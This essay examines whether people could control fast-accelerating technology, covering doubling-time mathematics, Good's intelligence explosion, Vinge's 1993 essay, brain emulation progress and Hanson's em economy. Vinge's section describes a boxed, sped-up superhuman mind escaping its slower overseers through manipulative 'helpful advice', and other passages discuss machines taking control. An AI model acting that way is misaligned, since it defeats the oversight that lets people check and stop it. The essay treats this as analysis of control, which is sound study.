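# Can humans control fast-accelerating technology, and what would limit its growth?

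## What do accelerating technology and control of it mean?

Technology accelerates when its rate of improvement rises. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have asked how far this could go, particularly once machines do some of the inventing. One route they discuss is to copy human brains into software, run the copies at high speed, and make as many as the hardware allows. This raises the questions of what would limit such growth and whether people could still direct it. The answers depend on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

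### Doubling times

Growth is exponential when a quantity's doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. Exponential growth can be very fast (twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million), but it is regular, so a planner who knows the rate knows how much notice to expect. Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. In singular growth, a special case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the model reaches infinity at a definite date. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a singular model must break down before that date.

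The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the standard example, which he takes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years. (Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that he no longer endorses the argument.)

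The table shows the year in which that schedule and two others reach each level. One of the two is exponential, and the other is a made-up schedule in which the first doubling takes 2 years, the second 2/2 of a year, the third 2/3 of a year and so on.

| Level (start = 1) | Exponential: 2 years per doubling | Super-exponential, not singular: *n*th doubling takes 2/*n* years | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
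|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 5.9 | 3.996 |
| about 1 million | 40 | 7.2 | two minutes before year 4 |
| infinity | never | never | 4 |

The middle schedule never reaches infinity, but by year 10 it has doubled more than eighty times, compared with five for the exponential one. Proof that growth cannot reach infinity is therefore little evidence about whether people could keep up with it.

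### Emulated minds and linked minds

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure into software that behaves as that brain would. The resulting mind is called an emulation. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Chalmers, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, requires only that the software simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so an emulation need not match its original neuron by neuron indefinitely. An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster than a human brain it runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

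Linked minds are minds that share information directly or act as one group. Examples would include brains joined by implants, a team of copies of one emulation, and a group of AI agents working on a common task.

### Control, and how long it takes

Controlling a technology means being able to see what is happening, decide what to do about it, change its course, and stop it. Each of these takes time, because people have to collect measurements, debate a response, build the change, and get any order to halt to everyone who would otherwise carry on. How much control is possible depends on how these delays compare with the technology's doubling time. If an authority needs one year to act on a problem, the technology grows by about 40 per cent in that time on the exponential schedule in the table. On the singular schedule, an authority that notices a problem in year 3, when the level is 4, acts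 in year 4, when the modelled level is infinite.

The mathematician John von Neumann worried about such time scales in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay in *Fortune* magazine. He observed that two centuries of faster machinery had mostly not shortened the time things took, because human reaction times and habits set that time. Faster technology had instead let people do larger things in the same time, over more and more of the earth, and this was coming to an end because the earth is finite. His clearest example was nuclear weapons, where he feared that even minor inventions could decide a war before an opponent could devise a countermeasure. He also thought that better control is essentially better communication of information, and that progress there was "explosive", so the means of seeing and deciding were improving too. A sped-up emulation would not be bound by the human reaction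 times that von Neumann took as fixed, but the people trying to supervise it still would be.

People who talk about controlling technology may want to steer it, set its pace, or stop it. Steering means influencing which forms of a technology people build and what they use it for. Setting its pace means influencing how soon each step comes, and stopping it means preventing any further steps. An argument against one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

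Von Neumann argued against trying to stop technology. He thought the branches of science and technology were so intertwined that, in the long run, suppressing any one of them would require ending all progress. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years. A ban would need worldwide enforcement, by an authority that could exist only after countries had settled their disputes. He also thought prohibition was contrary to the spirit of the industrial age. He recommended steering technology through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and abolishing war. He was least definite about pace. He asked whether people could adjust quickly enough, and answered that humans had passed similar tests before. This is weak evidence, because only a species that had survived its earlier tests could consider the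 question.

### Limits on pace and ceilings

A ceiling is the highest level a technology can reach, while a limit on pace determines how long it takes to get there. The two are easy to confuse because either one refutes the claim that growth will accelerate forever, but they have very different consequences for control.

Suppose physics sets a ceiling a million times above the present level, which is twenty doublings away. Reaching it takes forty years on the exponential schedule but four on the singular schedule, where the last ten doublings together take about a day and a half. The ceiling does nothing to slow the faster climb. Now add a bottleneck, an input that nobody can speed up and that therefore holds back the whole process. Suppose each new generation of chips needs a factory that takes a year to build, however fast its designers think. Each doubling after the first then takes a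 year, so the climb lasts twenty-one years, which gives people seventeen more years with the same ceiling.

Diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields less than the one before, may only slow progress, or they may become so steep that progress effectively stops. Chalmers writes that the known laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of speed or intelligence. A process that stopped at those limits could therefore, he argues, still end far above human capacity, and could get there in a relatively short time.

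### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam was summarising, so the phrase may be his own. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function tends to no limit, not even infinity. If the two men meant the term at all strictly, they were describing a breakdown of prediction more than infinite growth.

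Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

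Chalmers argues that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one better than any that humans could design. Humans designed the first such machine, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. He says the conclusion holds "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. The argument therefore allows for people stopping the process, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed.

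Good's reasoning makes continued improvement plausible, but it also leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last and how long the design work would take, so it gives neither the pace of improvement nor its limit. If the first machine's successor is 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent better, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines keep improving forever but level off about a fifth above where they started.

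Good's machines get better at thinking, but an emulated mind is at first only as good as the person it copies. Its advantages would be speed and number, which Chalmers treats as separate routes: a "speed explosion" of ever faster designers, and a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, an idea he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Neither requires a mind smarter than a human one.

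Good's view of this was mixed. His paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that people would have nothing left to invent after the first one, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that quotations of this passage usually drop the condition, and Chalmers's does. The condition is odd because it makes people depend on the machine for instructions on controlling it. Good also doubted that humans would understand the later designs, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thus conceded that people might lack the first of the four abilities, seeing. He put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even, and was wrong. His assistant told Barrat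 that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

### Vinge's essay

The modern debate about control starts with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might link people and computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

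Vinge expected a rupture because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would surpass humans as humans surpass other animals. Vinge allowed that this might never happen. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the day was as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Designers might then fail to automate their increasingly complex work, and hardware would level off below the level of a human mind. If the limit was any higher, he thought, nothing would prevent the rupture.

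Vinge first considered a ban. He argued that because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He claimed that this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Competition explains why one country's ban fails when its rivals have none, but it does not by itself explain why governments that were all equally frightened could not agree on a common ban. Von Neumann's point about worldwide enforcement supports that step better than anything in Vinge.

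Vinge's second argument was against confinement. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed keeping a superhuman device locked up or bound by rules, and examining its results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. At that ratio, the prisoner would have ten years to plan its next message during the first five minutes or so that the masters spent reading the last one.

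This argument is only about speed. Vinge called a human-level mind that runs fast "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speed adds everything: a dog's mind run for a thousand years would probably not arrive at a human insight. "Strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality, would be harder still to hold. But the prisoner's advantage depends on its masters taking its advice before they have checked it. They would be in a better position if they could let the machine wait, or switch it off between questions. Whether they could do so depends on competition. Vinge's case against built-in rules also depends on competition, because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and that rivals would choose the unrestricted one.

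Vinge preferred the route he called Intelligence Amplification, which uses networks and interfaces to make people and computers jointly smarter. He thought it was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. It was also well under way, though mostly without its developers thinking of it in those terms. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested mixed teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, software that would make a group more effective than its members, and direct links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. He expected the internet to progress fastest. He also preferred this route for an ethical reason, which was that it lets humans take part in what comes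 next.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also a safer route, but he admitted that he could not. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. Vinge concluded only that these projects deserved attention and might give people more options.

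Linking people with machines also complicates the idea of control. Vinge expected the new minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves to suit the problem at hand. Human control of a technology assumes that the people and the technology are separate, which would be hard to maintain for a group that was partly both. In his most hopeful version, humans become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", in that they might still give orders while others made the decisions.

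## How fast could technology grow once minds are emulated?

Whole brain emulation would give machines human abilities without anyone first working out how to design a mind. How fast technology would grow after that depends partly on the cost of making and running emulations, and partly on how software workers would change the economy.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out a three-step roadmap that later researchers still use. The first step is to scan a brain, which destroys it. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to follow nerve fibres 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. In the second step, software would interpret the images by lining them up, tracing each neuron from slice to slice,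 finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimating how each part behaves. In the third step, a computer would simulate the brain by updating every part from moment to moment, following rules for that type of part, while a simulated body and surroundings supplied sensations and carried out movements.

Emulating a brain requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. In principle, a complete list of its parts and the rules for how they affect each other would be enough, much as a programmer can emulate an old computer without knowing what its programs are for. But this works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the behaviour of larger parts doesn't depend on the fine detail inside smaller ones. Computers have it, since an engineer can predict what a logic circuit will do while ignoring the individual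 currents. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation, as turbulent fluids do.

Nobody has shown how much detail an emulation needs, so the roadmap gives estimates for several levels of detail. The table covers a human brain running at normal speed. The earlier date in the last column assumes that prices follow the trend for supercomputers as of 2008, and the later date assumes they follow the trend for ordinary computers as of the same year.

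| What the simulation tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year a $1 million computer would be fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
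| The same, plus concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 or 2093 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 or 2201 |

An informal poll at the workshop found a consensus that emulation would need a level of detail between individual neurons and small-molecule concentrations. Simulating the concentrations takes ten million times as much computing power as simulating the neurons, so the level required matters much more than how fast computers improve. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical level is enough. If computing prices follow the slower trend, only a project that spends about a billion dollars on its computer would meet that date.

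### Where emulation stands

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field up to September 2025. They count a model as an emulation only if it works internally the way the brain does, however similar its outputs are. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style. Asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

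Brain scanning has improved a great deal. Researchers have about ten complete wiring diagrams of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as well as complete diagrams of a female fruit fly's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. In the mouse, the largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human map is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, thanks to faster microscopes and AI software that does much of the tracing. At $100 each, the roughly 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace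 than those of a fish larva. The price may well fall further, since the latest tracing methods have cut the most important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more.

Interpretation is much further behind. Researchers published the first worm wiring diagram in 1986. By 2025, worm models with simulated bodies could reproduce particular behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain had predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But none of the animal simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues rated scored highly on all ten of their measures. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but much of what determines how they behave, such as the receptors at each synapse, doesn't show up in the images. Researchers fill the gap by recording living neurons, but the most they have recorded at once is about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.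 In mice the figure is about 1 per cent, and physical constraints will probably keep it low for a long time.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying those rules to scans of larger brains. This is a reasonable plan, but nobody knows whether rules learned from a worm or a fly will hold in a human cortex.

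Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for scanning facilities. A simple simulation of a mouse brain now needs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which a single top-end chip can deliver. It also needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle, and the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. On this evidence, a human emulation looks decades away unless AI takes over much of the neuroscience.

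### Labour that factories can make

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has spent many years studying what would happen if emulations, which he calls "ems", became cheap. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Training would get cheaper too, because employers could train a few ems intensively and then copy the best.

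Machines have replaced workers for centuries without setting off explosive growth. Hanson argues that this is because a machine replaces some labour but makes other labour more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of stable hands but raised that of machinists and car designers, and so far the second effect has usually been larger. He argues that emulations would take over a wide range of tasks at once, because a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a human at most things. Displaced workers would then have few tasks left to move to.

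Wages would fall, because if an emulation earned much more than it cost to run, somebody would profit by making another copy, and copying would continue until the gap had nearly closed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once emulations of a thousand different people compete for jobs, and their makers have found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Humans couldn't live on such wages. He expects them to retire on investment returns, which assumes that they own investments and can keep them. He concedes that strong worldwide regulation of copying could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

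The effect on growth follows from what economists call diminishing returns to capital. A standard textbook formula writes output as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents match the division of income in rich countries, where about two-thirds goes to wages. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, and it takes eight times as many machines to double it. Growth today therefore depends mainly on improvements in A. But suppose factories can make workers as well as machines. K and L then double together, output doubles too, and the larger output pays for the next round. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short article, Hanson uses this argument to suggest that the economy might double in a month, a week or even less, with natural resources still plentiful at first.

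This growth is exponential even if nobody invents anything. Its rate depends on how quickly the economy can reproduce its own equipment and on how much of its output it uses for that. Suppose the existing factories would need four weeks to duplicate all the economy's factories and hardware if they did nothing else. Because the new factories would start producing before the four weeks were up, the economy would double in about 2.8 weeks. If it used only a quarter of its output that way, it would double in about eleven weeks. Steadily improving technology would shorten these times, so growth could be super-exponential.

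Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without emulations. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that standard growth models typically produce explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. But "explosive" in this literature usually means growth of more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output takes about two and a half years to double, which is far slower than monthly doubling, where output grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

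Hanson's estimates have also changed. In 2008 he thought that being able to make workers quickly "could easily double or quadruple growth rates", for a doubling time of four to eight years, and he relied on cheaper and better computers for the rest of the speedup. By 2015 he thought that growth in inputs alone might be enough to double the economy in a month or less. In *The Age of Em* he bases his estimate of a few weeks partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass. The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. A reader of the economics blog Econlib defended it in 2016, arguing that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection, all of which could plausibly double in a month. Doubling the hardware that fast is doubtful, because a chip plant is much harder to duplicate than the same weight of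 ordinary machinery.

### The evidence from past eras

Hanson also bases the forecast on history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, describe the estimates well. The table gives the rounder figures from his 2008 article.

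| Era | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The last row doesn't quite follow from the others. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. The shorter range roughly follows from the model Hanson preferred in 2000, in which the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. If the next jump is the same size as one of three past jumps, the doubling time falls to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. One of those past jumps is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, and it isn't clear that those two kinds of growth are comparable.

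Hanson's preferred model puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when output should have been growing by 5 to 6 per cent a year, but the world economy has grown at roughly 3 per cent. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The preferred model then predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, and a simpler model, which just adds the eras together, predicted a 35-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold. The simpler model came closer, but its forecast of the next doubling time is much vaguer, ranging from under three weeks to four years.

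One objection is that two or three transitions are too few to extrapolate from, and Hanson largely grants this. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". The later abstract of the 2000 paper claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, on the same blog, he replies that people would be crazy to ignore whatever patterns they can find on the largest scales, even if they can't be very sure of them. That is a fair argument, but it supports taking a new era seriously more than it supports a figure in weeks.

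It is also unclear whether growth happened in separate eras. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the modern phase could be a new mode of growth or part of one continuous acceleration. When Hanson fitted a single accelerating curve, its average error was 10 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for his model of separate eras. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has only about three, which accounts for some of the better fit. The argument from copying is the better reason to expect fast growth, because it doesn't depend on this history.

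Judging by past transitions, people might get a few years' warning. Hanson calculates that if the next transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

### More minds and faster minds

All of this growth comes from having more minds. Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds would add much. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. Running one emulation at a thousand times human speed would therefore cost about as much as running a thousand at human speed, and would produce the same amount of thinking.

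Speed helps when each step of thinking depends on the one before, as in writing a single large program, or when somebody has to react to events. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast for these reasons, and thinks a roughly thousandfold speed-up would be typical.

The cost stays proportional to speed only as long as engineers can keep dividing the work among more processors. A brain's work divides well because its neurons all work at once, but the processors have to exchange signals, and adding more processors doesn't make the signals travel faster. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Hanson's factor of a million is a conjecture, since nobody has yet run a faithful simulation of a mammalian brain at any speed. At the electrical level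 of detail in the 2008 roadmap, a thousandfold speed-up would need 10²⁵ calculations per second for each mind.

The speed of light also limits conversation. Hanson calculates that emulations running a thousand times faster than humans need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. At a speed-up of a million, the limit would be 15 metres. Physical work doesn't speed up with the mind. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than humans, moving goods across a city would seem extremely slow, and a robot body that felt natural would be about a millimetre tall.

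The speed of growth strongly affects who could keep control. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the year a human authority might need to act on a problem. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience each month as 83 years, so growth would seem slower to it than industrial growth has seemed to humans. Emulations might therefore have plenty of time to understand and steer such an economy, while humans would have almost none.

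### Would an emulation need a body?

Arnold Kling, another economist, has objected that a brain may not work as a mind without a body. Sandberg and Bostrom propose simulating a body too. They estimate that simulating all the muscles in detail would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundred-millionth of what simulating the brain at the electrical level would take. They also suggest that fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones might be enough, though a new emulation might need time to get used to its body.

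This addresses the cost of a body better than it addresses which bodily signals a mind depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the whole body, and list hormones among the factors that might be necessary. If simulated signals are enough, the objection hardly matters to Hanson's economics, because software bodies are as easy to copy as software brains. If a mind needed a living body, factories could not make workers as fast as they make computers, and most of the extra growth would disappear.

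### A brief stage?

A more damaging objection is that AI not copied from any particular brain may arrive before emulation or soon after it. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that AI might overtake emulation. Neuroscience could help it do so, since an engineer can borrow a few principles from the brain without a complete scan.

Based on the rate of progress up to 2016, Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated workers. This now looks much less plausible, because AI has since advanced much faster than he allowed for, while emulation has not got beyond partial models of worms and flies.

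Even if emulations came first, their era could be short, because cheap copying would allow a million copies of the best AI researchers to work on inventing their own replacements. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he expects improvement in computer hardware, which has driven much of AI's progress, to slow down. He also argues that about half of the growth in an emulation economy could come from simply making more emulations. The economy would then double twice for each step that innovation takes towards human-level AI, so ten remaining steps would take twenty doublings, which he calls "a long age of em". That age would be long in economic terms, but at one doubling a month it would last only twenty calendar months, or more than 1,600 years as experienced by an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human.

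Hanson's growth argument would mostly still hold if other kinds of AI came before emulations. He wrote in 2008 that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans would be sufficient for very rapid growth, and the formula for output doesn't require the workers to be copies of people. However, people would know less about the workers in advance. An emulation would start with a human's memories and habits, so people could use their long experience with humans to judge what it wanted, but they have no comparable experience with other kinds of AI.

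## What would linking minds together add?

Hanson's economy grows by adding minds that work side by side, as people do now. Linking those minds more closely could make a group of the same size more capable, which might speed up growth further. The gain would depend on what the minds share, how quickly they share it, and whether the work divides into parts.

### More minds or a better mind

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence is what Vinge called weakly superhuman, a human-level mind that runs fast. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence, like Vinge's strong kind, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

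Adding minds has a different effect from improving one. Suppose a mind has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. A hundred independent tries give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand make success almost certain, provided somebody can recognise the right answer. If the problem is beyond that kind of mind, the chance is zero however many times it tries. A better mind raises the chance of success on each try. Links between minds can raise it too, when one member's partial result gives another a better start.

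Bostrom expects groups to do best on problems whose parts people can solve and check separately. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could match a great novelist. But he thinks a group whose members shared their thoughts closely enough might amount to a single mind of higher quality.

### Joined brains

People already link their minds by talking. Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud and found that all of the languages convey about 39 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put deliberate human behaviour at only about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second,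 and each character of English carries about one bit because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. The two figures differ partly because Coupé and colleagues counted how surprising each syllable is given only the one before it. At one bit per character, speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12 bits per second.

The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain is the bottleneck, so an implant would send a person's deliberate thoughts to a computer no faster than a telephone could. If they are right, the 100 bits per second that Vinge hoped to send into the brain is about ten times what a healthy person can deliberately send out.

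In experiments, direct links between human brains have been far slower than talking. Grau and colleagues (2014) sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. The sender imagined moving either hands or feet to signal each bit. Electrodes on the scalp detected which, and the signal went to France over the internet. Magnetic pulses to the back of the receiver's head then produced a flash of light for one value and none for the other. The link carried two or three bits a minute, hundreds of times slower than speech. In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang and colleagues connected three people at a time to play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed turning, and each sent a yes or no to a receiver who could not see this. The five groups chose correctly 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

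Electrodes inside the brain read signals much better. Willett and colleagues (2023) used them to decode the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second on the scale used for typists, though with a large vocabulary the software got about one word in four wrong. A link between two brains would also have to put detailed information into a brain, which is harder.

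All of these links carry messages, but Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider merging two minds into one. They describe this as a split-brain operation in reverse. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, patients in some experiments can't name an object shown only to the right half. Sotala and Valpola suggest that enough artificial fibres between two people might produce a single mind. They propose using an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people could each get used to an exocortex, and engineers could then connect the two devices. They add that people might copy and share memories this way without merging permanently.

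Their argument assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, processes most kinds of information in roughly the same way, so that engineers need to copy only one general method. It also assumes that scientists can understand that method well enough to build compatible hardware, and that areas of the cortex can already learn to exchange information with each other. The assumption about scientists' understanding looks optimistic, because researchers can still work out little of a neuron's behaviour from its wiring. The two halves of one brain also grow up together, whereas two adults would have spent decades developing separate ways of representing the world.

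Sotala and Valpola conceded that the implants of their time fell short by several orders of magnitude, but thought the remaining work was to scale them up. The first people to receive a Neuralink implant still got only about a thousand electrodes each, and matching the natural bundle would take roughly 200,000 times as many connections. Even then, a merged mind might attend to only one thing at a time, as each person did before, in which case it would not act much faster than one person.

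### Copies of one emulation

Copies of an emulation would avoid most of this difficulty because they would begin with the same memories, skills, vocabulary and habits of work, and would need little explanation from one another. After copying, however, each would have its own experiences. To share them, the copies would have to talk or write like anyone else, unless somebody learned how to merge the memories of two copies.

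Copying also takes time. An emulation at the electrical level of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap takes up about 10,000 terabytes. Sending it over a trillion-bit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours, which an emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 would experience as two and a half years. Extra connections would shorten the wait, but a fast team would still have reason to make copies near where it needed them. Hanson expects emulations to make many short-lived copies of themselves, called "spurs", that each do one task and then end or retire.

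No emulation exists, so nobody has tested such a team. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups would coordinate unusually well, and could act politically as well as do productive work. His argument about competition depends on how freely owners could copy and discard emulations.

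Copies of one AI model are the nearest existing thing to linked minds. The LessWrong post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that such copies should collaborate better than humans because their internal settings are identical, so what one gains from further training can be passed to all. A commenter replied that this works only if the results of separate training can be combined. Training a model for one task slightly worsens it at others, the commenter pointed out, so a million separately trained copies probably won't merge into one model with all their skills. The same problem might well arise in merging the memories of emulations.

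Copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many minds average their estimates of something, and the errors of any two minds have correlation ρ. However large the group, its average is no more accurate than that of 1/ρ independent minds. At a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are about as accurate as two independent minds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from one of the AI company's research teams, gives examples of how alike its copies are. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their first separate version of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Emulations with years of separate experience would be more varied, but would also have less in common to build on.

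### What makes large groups inefficient

One drawback is the amount of communication needed. If everyone in a group of *n* members talks to everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten members make 45 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. A hierarchy needs only *n* − 1 links, because each member except the one at the top reports to one manager, but the managers must summarise what passes through them and may leave out something important.

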